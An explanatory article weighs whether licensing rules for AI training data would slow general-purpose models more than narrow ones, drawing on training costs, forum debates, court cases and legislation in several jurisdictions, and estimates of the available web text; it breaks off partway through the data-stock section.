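# Would Licensing Requirements on Training Data Slow General AI Models More Than Narrow Ones?

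## General models, narrow models and the argument about licensing

A licensing requirement for AI training data lets a developer train a model on someone's material only with the rights holder's permission or in return for payment. The largest AI models learn from trillions of words, mostly from web pages, books and other works whose owners never gave permission. Countries differ on whether the law already requires permission, and the question remains in dispute.

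Some people who worry about the pace of AI development see an opportunity in licensing requirements for training data, which they expect to slow general models more than narrow ones. General models learn from broad data and serve many unrelated tasks, while developers build or adapt narrow models for one task or field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or searching case law. If these people are right, a copyright rule could delay general AI without slowing narrow AI much.

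### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, and doing so well requires it to have learned a good deal of grammar, fact and common patterns of reasoning. Because the text doesn't need to be labeled, almost any human writing can be used for pretraining.

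Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. Sometimes the reward comes from human ratings. When a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a piece of code, the reward is called verifiable and needs no human judge.

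*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building one such model at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.4 trillion words, of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge. Training the larger of the two Olmo 3 models took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining and the short stages attached to it took all but nine of those days. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research used to develop the training process.

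The imbalance is steeper when counted in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining text. It also reports that SmolLM3, another open model, used 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training (counted once, however often the model sees them). Such counts understate reinforcement learning, where the model writes most of the text it learns from.

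The sequence of training stages has stayed much the same. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) lists, in order, pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the later stages have become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. It also identifies pretraining as the stage most sensitive to policies on access to training data.

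Developers have needed more training text as their computing power, or compute, has grown. A developer with more compute can enlarge the model, lengthen the training text, or do both. Enlarging the model alone eventually stops helping, because a very large model trained on too little text begins to memorise it and stops improving on new text. Lengthening the text alone also stops helping, because a small model can learn only so much from the extra text. Increasing both together has reduced error the most for a given amount of compute, a pattern that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws.

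### General and narrow as ends of a scale

No sharp line separates general from narrow models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one function or domain. GPT-5 fits this definition, but the report also lists AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, because researchers can adapt a protein-structure model to related jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. Most people would call AlphaFold 3 narrow, since all its tasks involve molecules. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) treats the vagueness of terms such as "general purpose" and "frontier" as itself an obstacle to regulation. It is more useful to think of a scale, with chatbots near one end and single-purpose predictors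 near the other, and to ask where on it a licensing rule would have an effect.

How much licensing affects a narrow model depends mainly on where its data comes from. Some developers train a narrow model from scratch on data specific to the task. AlphaFold, the best-known example, was trained on protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures, so a rule about books and web pages would barely affect it.

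Others start from a finished general model and train it further. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, did this with its coding model Composer 2. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier coding models like this go through a midtraining stage of hundreds of billions of tokens after the base model is complete, and much of that data is long records of software work. The coding model described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) used less data after pretraining, with roughly 60 billion tokens of midtraining followed by three full passes over about 40 billion tokens of mostly programming examples. A developer of such a model may hold a licence for every token added in these stages and still depend on trillions of unlicensed tokens used to train the base model.

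A last group of narrow models depends on one rights holder's collection. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search tool for case law using material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, and Thomson Reuters sued in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Such models use tiny amounts of text compared with language models, but a single owner can refuse to license it, and there may be no good substitute.

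### Four ways to be slow

A licensing rule could slow a model in four ways: it could lower the model's score for the same compute, lengthen the time needed to reach a given level of ability, raise the cost of reaching that level, or put it out of reach however much the developer spends.

These measures can give different results in practice, because developers can often trade one for another. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team resumed reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 chips. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement lists gains including more than five points on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition used as a standard test, and more than twenty on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. At the same two dollars per chip-hour, the extra run would cost about $226,000, or about 8% of the original cost. So if a rule took five points off a model's mathematics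 score, a team in Ai2's position might recover them with three more weeks and a quarter of a million dollars, and the final score would show no effect. It is less clear that more reinforcement learning could give a model knowledge of books left out of its training data. For that loss, the relevant measure might be the last one, a level the model does not reach.

The comparison between general and narrow models can depend on whether licensing costs are measured in dollars or relative to a project's other costs. A $50 million licence bill would add 5 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar general model, while a $1 million bill would add 50 per cent to the cost of a $2 million narrow one. The burden would be much heavier for the narrow project, even though its bill is one-fiftieth the size.

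### Where the argument came from

The 2022 post *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a constant subject. It started from a view common on the forum, that rapid gains in AI ability leave too little time for safety research, and inferred that steps to reduce ability are worthwhile. Companies were training large language models on a great deal of unlicensed data, and the post argued that requiring licenses would "severely reduce" the data available and, with it, the models' capabilities. It also suggested that a wealthy backer could fund a lawsuit by artists who objected to OpenAI's use of their images to train its picture generator Dalle 2, as the investor Peter Thiel had funded the suits against the news site Gawker. The post did not compare general with narrow models, but the comparison is a natural extension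 because the argument depends on how much data language models use.

In the replies, one participant worried that a shortage of text might push developers towards a more dangerous kind of AI. This writer thought a model that learns by predicting text, such as GPT-3, seemed "a lot more benign" than an agent that learns its goals through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning needs far less data, especially copyrighted data, so a shortage would affect it less. Others thought the most capable systems would combine the two methods anyway, and they have turned out to be right. Olmo 3 and Laguna, for example, are both pretrained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning. A shortage of text could still lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, but it is unclear how much.

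Another reply held that the rule would favour giant companies, which can pay to license or create data, along with places that have little respect for the law. A third writer argued that most training data comes from the internet, so no government can stop people from copying it without monitoring everyone's use of the web, and that a burden on American companies alone would give an advantage to groups elsewhere. Another objection was that anyone who wants to ban such models should argue for a ban openly.

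The question came up again in December 2022, when a newcomer asked *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data*, and the answer pointed to the earlier thread. The only person to reply to *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) said that lawsuits speed progress up very slightly, because they make simulated data a higher priority. They thought a somewhat smaller training set would make a difference of a few hours of training. They gave no measurements, but clearly stated the opposite view.

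In late 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. *NYT is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for alleged copyright*, a post on the case, doubted that training on copyrighted text is infringement under current American law but argued that lawmakers should make it so. One reader welcomed the proposal because creators could set their own prices, which would spread some of the profits of automation, and because a smaller supply of training data could slow AI and leave more time for safety work and regulation. The same reader did not expect agents trained by reinforcement learning alone to catch up quickly, even under restrictions, because models that start from a large body of human text were so clearly the most promising approach for the next few years. Another participant thought the lawsuit hardly mattered for capability, since the *Times* made up so little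 of GPT-4's training data. That may well be true of one newspaper, but it leaves open what would happen if every copyright owner could require a license.

Outside the forums, the reply about rich companies has lasted longest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, argued in Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) that requiring authorisation would limit competition to firms that have their own troves of data or can afford to buy access. Michael Carrier and Derek Slater have made a similar case, including in Lawfare. Copyhype (2025), a blog on copyright law, answered that they had things backwards and had misdiagnosed why a few companies dominate AI. Both sides could be partly right when it comes to speed. If only the richest developers can afford to comply, licensing may slow the field as a whole without slowing its leaders.

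### The argument in five premises

Put together in its strongest form, the case that licensing would slow general models more than narrow ones needs five claims.

1. General models improve with the amount and variety of the text they learn from.
2. Most of that text would need a licence.
3. Repeated and synthetic text cannot make up the loss.
4. Bought and commissioned text cannot make it up either.
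5. Narrow models need less data, or their developers already have the rights to it.

The amount and variety of training data are separate parts of the opening premise. A rule might leave developers with plenty of text, but mostly old books and government documents, and a model trained on it could be fluent yet lack information about the last seventy years. OpenAI made this point in a statement to Britain's House of Lords, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. The company argued that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" and that public-domain books and drawings would yield at best an interesting experiment. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written without such a stake, contains the milder claim that pending copyright rulings may limit developers'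 ability to build powerful models by limiting their access to data.

How much training material would need a licence depends on how much is free to use and on how the rule treats works whose owners have stated no terms. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) examined LAION-5B, one of the largest public image collections, and found that fewer than one image in ten thousand was clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Some owners of images without licence information may not mind their use in training. An opt-in rule, which forbids training unless the owner has agreed, would still exclude all those images. An opt-out rule, which permits training unless the owner has reserved the work, would keep them, and the three researchers judge that approach more practical and less distorting.

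The two premises about substitutes cover what a developer would try next. One option is to train on the permitted text several times, or on synthetic data, which a model or program produces. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that governments should use data as a lever over advanced AI, but it lists among the weaknesses of this approach that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise. The other option is to pay for existing works or for people to write new ones. The usual obstacle is the number of owners. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) sides with creators but acknowledges that the volume of texts and the number of rights holders make clearing the rights very expensive. A developer can also combine these options, so the argument requires that repetition, synthetic data and purchase fall short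 even when used together.

The premises about text and its substitutes, if true, show only that general models would slow down. The comparison therefore depends on the claim about narrow models, and licensing would affect the three kinds differently. A developer who trains from scratch on measurements may need no licence. One who depends on a single owner's archive needs only one licence, but may not get it. The EFF warns that licensing could also make scientific research that mines large numbers of published works prohibitively expensive, which would slow some specialised models too. Models adapted from a general one would be slowed by whatever slows the base model, unless their developers can keep using a base model from before the rule.

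## What licensing rules would require and whom they would reach

The term "licensing requirement" covers rules that would affect a training collection in very different ways. Courts and lawmakers have four main options, which differ most in how they treat works whose owners have said nothing about AI training.

### Four rules

The lightest rule requires only that a developer obtain its copies lawfully. The developer may train on any book it has bought and any web page open to the public, and the rights holder has no say over the training itself. The developer cannot use pirated libraries or text copied from behind a paywall, but with enough money it can replace much of that material by buying one copy of each missing book.

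Under an opt-out rule, a developer may train on a work unless its owner has reserved it, usually through a signal that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can read. The developer loses only the reserved works, so the size of the loss depends on how easy it is to reserve a work and how many owners do it.

Under an opt-in rule, nobody may train on a work until its owner agrees. This excludes works whose owners refuse, have never heard of the issue, or can't be traced, as can happen with a dead author's heirs. Developers can still train on text that is openly licensed, that they own, or that they have licensed by contract.

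Under a compulsory licence, the law permits the training and sets a payment, and owners can't refuse, so a developer can still use its whole collection. Such a rule slows a developer only by costing it money, which is why the basis of the fee matters. A fee per work rises with each book added, while a share of revenue is the same whether the developer trained on a thousand books or a million, so it gives no reason to use less text.

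Supporters of opt-in regard it as ordinary copyright law. *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (Kaufman, 2025) describes permission as copyright's default and argues that AI training generally needs the author's express consent. Kaufman is an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, whose business is licensing, and so has a stake in the answer. Part of the case rests on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice the author. Kaufman quotes the copyright advocate Neil Turkewitz, who thinks a compulsory licence for training would fail that test because training could use up a work's whole value in one transaction. Turkewitz also considers an opt-out a "formality", a step authors must take to keep their rights, and the treaty forbids formalities.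 If courts agreed, treaty members would lose two of the four options, compulsory licensing and opt-out.

### Five hard cases

The rules differ most on material that nobody has clearly offered or refused. The table shows how each rule would treat five kinds of such material, leaving aside privacy law.

| Material | Lawful copy | Opt-out | Opt-in | Compulsory licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post with no licence notice | Usable | Usable unless reserved | Excluded until the author agrees | Usable, payment owed |
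| Code under a permissive licence | Usable | Usable unless reserved | Usable on the licence's terms | Usable, payment may not be due |
| Bought and scanned book | Usable | Usable unless reserved | Excluded without a further agreement | Usable, payment owed |
| Users' own chats | Usable | Usable unless the user objects | Usable if accepting the terms of service counts as consent | Usable, payment depends on the terms |
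| Text written by another model | Usable, since US copyright does not cover it | Same | Same | Usable, no author to pay |

The blog post matters most, because so much of the web resembles it. Copyright arises when someone writes the post, even without a notice, so an author who says nothing keeps all rights. Google has argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court rejected that argument in November 2026. The adviser was considering chatbot answers, not training, but an opt-in rule would rest on the same distinction between permission to read and permission to reuse. An opt-out rule would leave the post in the training data, sometimes against its author's wishes, because the usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that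 lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid, and a blogger on a hosting platform often doesn't control it.

Programmers who use a permissive licence have already agreed to the reuse of their code, on a condition. The common MIT licence, for example, allows any reuse as long as the author's name and the licence text stay with the copy. A trained model doesn't reliably keep either. Programmers who had posted code on GitHub sued Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that training the coding assistant Copilot on it violated open-source licences. In February 2026 a federal appeals court heard argument on a side issue, whether the law against removing copyright notices applies only when the copy is identical (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026*, 2026). The Alliance lobbies for rights holders. A strict reading of the licence condition would take much of the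 free code out of an opt-in collection, which would affect coding models first.

Buying a book does not give the buyer permission to copy its text. Whether scanning it for training requires permission depends on the licensing rule, and publishers have begun to prepare for an opt-out rule. Penguin Random House started printing a reservation against AI training on its copyright pages in 2024. A crawler can't read a notice on paper, and a developer who scans millions of books would have to build a check for it.

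Under an opt-in rule, lawyers would argue over whether users who accept a chatbot's terms of service have agreed to let the company train on their messages. A person who types a long message to a chatbot owns the copyright in it, and the terms give the company permission to use it. Consumer chatbots commonly train on conversations unless the user changes a setting. Even if accepting the terms counts as agreement, users can license only their own words, so someone who pastes in a newspaper article can't license the article. The supply of chats grows with the number of users, so treating acceptance as agreement would mostly help companies with popular general chatbots.

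In the United States, all four rules would allow training on text written by another model. The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author.

### The United States: lawful copies, for now

American law has no special rule for AI training. Copying without permission is legal if it counts as fair use, which judges decide case by case. They ask, among other things, whether the new use serves a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

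In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied that test to language models, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude chatbot. Judge William Alsup found that training on their books was fair use, because the model learned from them to produce new text and did not replace them. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown them away. He found this was fair use too, because in his view it only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But he found that fair use did not excuse downloading millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, so the ruling amounts to the lawful-copy rule.

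Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, and the judge rejected objections that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). It compensates owners for past copying but gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It therefore deters piracy but leaves companies as free to buy and scan books as they were under Alsup's ruling.

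The same rate would hurt a small developer far more. A team that had trained a specialised model on 1,000 pirated books would owe $3 million, more than the total computing bill of $2.75 million for Olmo 3. A big company can also afford to replace pirated books with bought ones. Piracy rules probably burden small developers of both general and narrow models more than large ones, but developers of narrow models need fewer books.

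In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the narrow ground that the authors had offered no real evidence that Llama harmed the market for their work. He wrote that in many other cases training without permission would be illegal. His concern was dilution. A model trained on romance novels, for example, could produce so many new ones that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if it copies none of them.

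Dilution would affect general models more than narrow ones. A chatbot that can write in any genre competes with a very wide range of authors, while a model that sorts medical papers by topic competes with none of the people who wrote them. If appeals courts adopted Chhabria's reasoning, it would come closer than any current American rule to producing the outcome that the licensing argument predicts. A narrow model that competes with its source would still fare badly, as Ross Intelligence found when an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters's victory in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

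Neither San Francisco ruling binds other courts, and copyright owners have dozens of cases pending. The executive branch has taken the developers' side. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law, and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes these positions and the federal bills.

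The TRAIN Act, the best known of the bills, would let copyright holders obtain a developer's training records to find out whether their work was used, but it would not require a licence. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2025, and two House members introduced a House version in January 2026. California's AB 412, as introduced in 2025, would similarly require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had trained on and answer owners who asked. Other federal proposals would go further and make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. They include the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

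Disclosure bills could still slow training indirectly. Owners who can see the records can sue, and developers may decide that a disputed source is not worth the risk. Record-keeping also takes more work as the number of sources grows, so it is a larger task for a team that scrapes the whole web than for one that trains on a few known databases. Federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Giella, the Congressional Research Service's updated *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* concluded that courts are applying existing copyright doctrine to AI without any AI-specific statute. Giella lists opt-outs and compulsory licences among the options still open to Congress.

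### The European Union: an opt-out and an adviser's opinion

The European Union adopted an opt-out rule in its 2019 copyright directive. Under Article 4, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved them. The directive defines this mining as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects. A university chemist can therefore train a model on journals that the library subscribes to, including those whose publishers have barred companies from mining them. Because much specialised scientific modelling takes place in universities, European law already favours some narrow developers.

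Lawmakers wrote Article 4 before chatbots became popular, and lawyers have disagreed over whether it covers them. The question reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on Like Company's articles and repeated those articles in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

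On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, published his opinion on the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the Court not to answer the training questions. He found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use covered by the special right the publisher relied on. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

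The judges are deliberating and have not ruled. If they follow Szpunar in full, they will declare the training questions inadmissible, and Europe will still have no judgment on whether Article 4 covers training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he calls some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional and reserves the right to refine them in future cases.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits on Szpunar's version of the exception. A developer may not collect from plainly illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection, and it must respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid signal, along with Google-Extended, a setting that lets a site refuse Google's AI training while staying in its search results. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough, if current crawlers reliably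 understand it. The easier it becomes to reserve a work, the closer an opt-out rule comes to an opt-in one for sites whose owners pay attention. Personal blogs and abandoned forums would mostly stay available.

Szpunar was stricter about answers that a chatbot builds from pages it looks up when asked. These may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot got past a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that a reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot may still repeat the facts in an article. Limiting these answers might make a chatbot less useful for news, but it wouldn't reduce what the underlying model can learn in training.

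Two of the disputes behind the case determine whether copyright covers training at all. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training as such is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not store protected expression. If that were right, a rule based on the right to copy could cover collecting texts but not training on them. Szpunar concludes that using works for training does involve copying them, but that the exception permits it. He also concludes, contrary to Kaufman and Turkewitz, that the Berne Convention's test for exceptions doesn't require a narrower reading of the exception.

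The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals from outside Europe offer AI as a service and creators still don't get a fair share. The Society is a group of scholars, and according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, no stakeholder funds or instructs it. Its concern about who would gain from stricter rules resembles the objection in the forum debates that licensing suits the richest companies.

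*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank that Meta paid for, estimates how the choice of rule would affect the EU's GDP. In its central scenario, an unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion by 2035, and an opt-out rule would preserve €942 billion of that compared with an opt-in rule. The remaining €258 billion is the cost of letting owners reserve their works. These figures add up only if the opt-in rule delivers none of the gain. Biga assumes that an opt-in rule would substantially slow AI development and then calculates what the slowdown would cost, so the estimate isn't evidence that the slowdown would happen.

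The brief is more useful in explaining how opt-in would cause harm. Economists call the problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many owners can veto the use of a collection that nobody can make good use of it. This affects a web-scale collection far more than a narrow one drawn from a handful of publishers.

### Britain and India

British law is stricter than the EU's on paper. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected text in Britain to train a commercial model needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style opt-out as its preferred reform, but ministers retreated from the proposal after musicians and authors protested. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required the government to report on the subject but did not change the copyright rule.

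*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026), a position paper from the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute, proposes treating commercial training without a licence as infringement but making the licence compulsory. Developers without their own agreements with rights holders would pay a levy. One part would be due each time they carried out a major training run or fine-tuned a model on new data, and another would depend on how much the model produced for paying customers. An independent trust would distribute the money to creators and cultural projects.

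This proposal is unusual in targeting large models. Its training levy would apply to organisations that train or substantially adapt general-purpose generative models above a threshold of compute or capability. A small firm with a contract-reading tool would presumably pay nothing. Yet the paper's worked example is a company that builds a music generator, which most people would consider fairly narrow. Drafters would have to decide whether such a model counts as general-purpose, since that would affect what the company owes.

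India has come closest to adopting a compulsory licence for AI training. In December 2025 a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended one that would let developers use any work they had lawfully accessed, without allowing owners to refuse. A single central body would collect royalties, set as a share of each developer's revenue from AI systems, and pass them on to rights holders. The proposal was published for comment and would need legislation. It would remove almost nothing from a training collection except pirated copies. A laboratory that earned little would pay little, however much text it used for training. The rule might reduce the profits of the most successful chatbot companies, but it would give them legal certainty.

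### Training done abroad

Copyright law generally applies country by country, and a developer can train in one country and sell in another. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, starts from the EU's rules on conflicts between national laws, under which the copyright law of the country where the training took place applies. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. A developer who copies the works and trains the model outside the EU, then sells only the finished model in the EU, does not infringe Article 4.

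The EU has tried to narrow this gap through its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, states that this duty should apply even when the mining happens outside the EU. The law professor Alexander Peukert opposes this reading because it disregards the territorial limits of copyright, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, so a court could still side with Peukert.

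The AI Act's copyright duty covers only general-purpose models. A company that trains a narrow model, such as an essay scorer, in Texas and sells it in Paris escapes both the copyright directive and the AI Act's copyright rules, while a chatbot company that does the same escapes only the directive. This gap favours narrow developers on paper, but in practice the largest general developers lose little because they already do much of their training in the United States. Small developers can train abroad too, since a narrow model needs only a short run and renting foreign chips for one is cheap.

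Biga treats this mobility as a reason against strict rules in Europe, since companies would leave. The same mobility means that a strict rule in one region would mostly move general AI training elsewhere rather than slow it. The Southampton proposal would avoid this problem by requiring any company that sells in Britain to register and pay, wherever it trained its model. That works only if the British market is worth the cost. A single medium-sized country could collect a levy this way but would have trouble making a global company retrain a model without reserved works.

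### Models already trained

A rule that applies to future training leaves today's models in use, unless the law treats a finished model as a copy of its training data. Two European courts ruled differently on this in November 2025. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any had taken place in Britain. The judge held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs, and Getty obtained permission to appeal. In Munich, a court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of several well-known German songs, and that this counted as copying. Under the Munich approach, a model could be unlawful because of the passages it can reproduce, but not because of everything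 in its training data.

Private agreements can go further than either court did. In November 2025, the record company Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno, a start-up whose model composes songs. Under the deal, Suno will phase out its current models and replace them with licensed ones, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025). Suno had little choice, because a few large companies own most of the recordings that a music model needs. A general developer would face many more owners, few of whom could demand that it withdraw a whole model. In Bartz, for example, Anthropic had to pay and to destroy its pirated files, but it kept its models.

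A licensing rule that exempts existing models would have little effect on narrow models adapted from general ones. Companies and non-profits have released many general models as open weights, which anyone can download and keep. A hospital group could go on adapting one of these for years to summarise patient notes, using its own data and no newly collected web text. The base model would gradually become outdated on recent events and new drugs, but the hospital could supply much of that information itself. The developer of the next general model would still be subject to the rule, since a larger pretraining run usually means collecting more text. Companies that already have strong general models would keep that lead over newcomers.

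### Models trained on other models' text

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer obtain some of what the stronger model learned from its training text without copying that text. Suppose an opt-in rule stops a developer from training on a million novels, but another company trained its model on them before the rule took effect. The developer could pay that company for stories and explanations generated by its model, train on those, and get some of the benefit of the novels without licensing any of them.

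Copyright gives the company behind the stronger model little protection against distillation. As Giella describes, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author. Text that a model writes on its own therefore has no copyright, except where it repeats a protected passage, whose author keeps the rights. British law differs because a 1988 statute gives copyright in computer-generated works to the person who arranged for their creation. Companies that want to stop distillation mostly have to rely on contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

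Contracts bind only those who agree to them and are hard to enforce abroad. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself.

A legislature could close the gap by extending its licensing rule to models trained on the output of unlicensed ones. An inspector would then have to establish which model generated a given text and what that model was trained on, perhaps in another country and several years earlier. Public web pages already contain a good deal of unlabelled machine-generated text, so even a careful developer might not know whether it had complied.

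Narrow developers gain the most from this gap and face the least legal risk. A firm building a model to sort insurance claims can use a general model to generate thousands of labelled examples. This may comply with the general model's terms of service, depending on how those terms define a competitor. General developers who trail the leaders also gain, but the terms exclude them as competitors. The leaders have no stronger model to learn from, so they would have to find another way to replace any text they lost to a licensing rule.

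## How much text exists and how much of it is free to use

How much a general developer would lose under a strict licensing rule depends on how much text exists and what share of it anyone may reuse without asking permission. Researchers have estimated the total, but the best guide to the free share is a handful of collections that research teams have built from text with open terms.

### Counting the public text

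The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when language models would use up the text that people have made public. They revised their method and forecast in 2024.

The revised estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index, which is about 250 billion but could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies most open training sets. At about 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that varied each input within its range of uncertainty gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

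They also based an estimate on the number of people writing text instead of the number of web pages. Using user statistics from large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled that amount to the number of internet users in each year and added up the years, which gave about 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes private messages and posts on closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit on the public stock. Training on the closed material could delay a shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and rival companies control different parts of it.

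Much of the web is useless for training, so the team discounted the 510 trillion tokens for quality. Earlier experiments had found that models do as well or better when developers discard most web text, and from these the team judged that between 10 and 40 per cent of it is usable once duplicates are removed. They then raised the figure by up to five times, because a model can learn more from a text by seeing it several times. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion and multiplying by three gives about 300 trillion, the estimate Epoch AI published, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion measures how much training the stock can support, and the distinct text behind it is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

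The 2022 version was much more pessimistic. It counted only high-quality text, which it assumed was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. It put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it by 2024. Later work found that carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated collections do, which made the usable stock about five times larger. Training on the same text more than once added another factor of two to five. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the entire 2022 estimate. The 2024 figure could also turn out too low, because the usable stock grows when developers learn to filter better as well as when people write more.

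### From a stock to a date

To estimate when training sets would use up the stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues needed to know how fast the sets were growing. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens.

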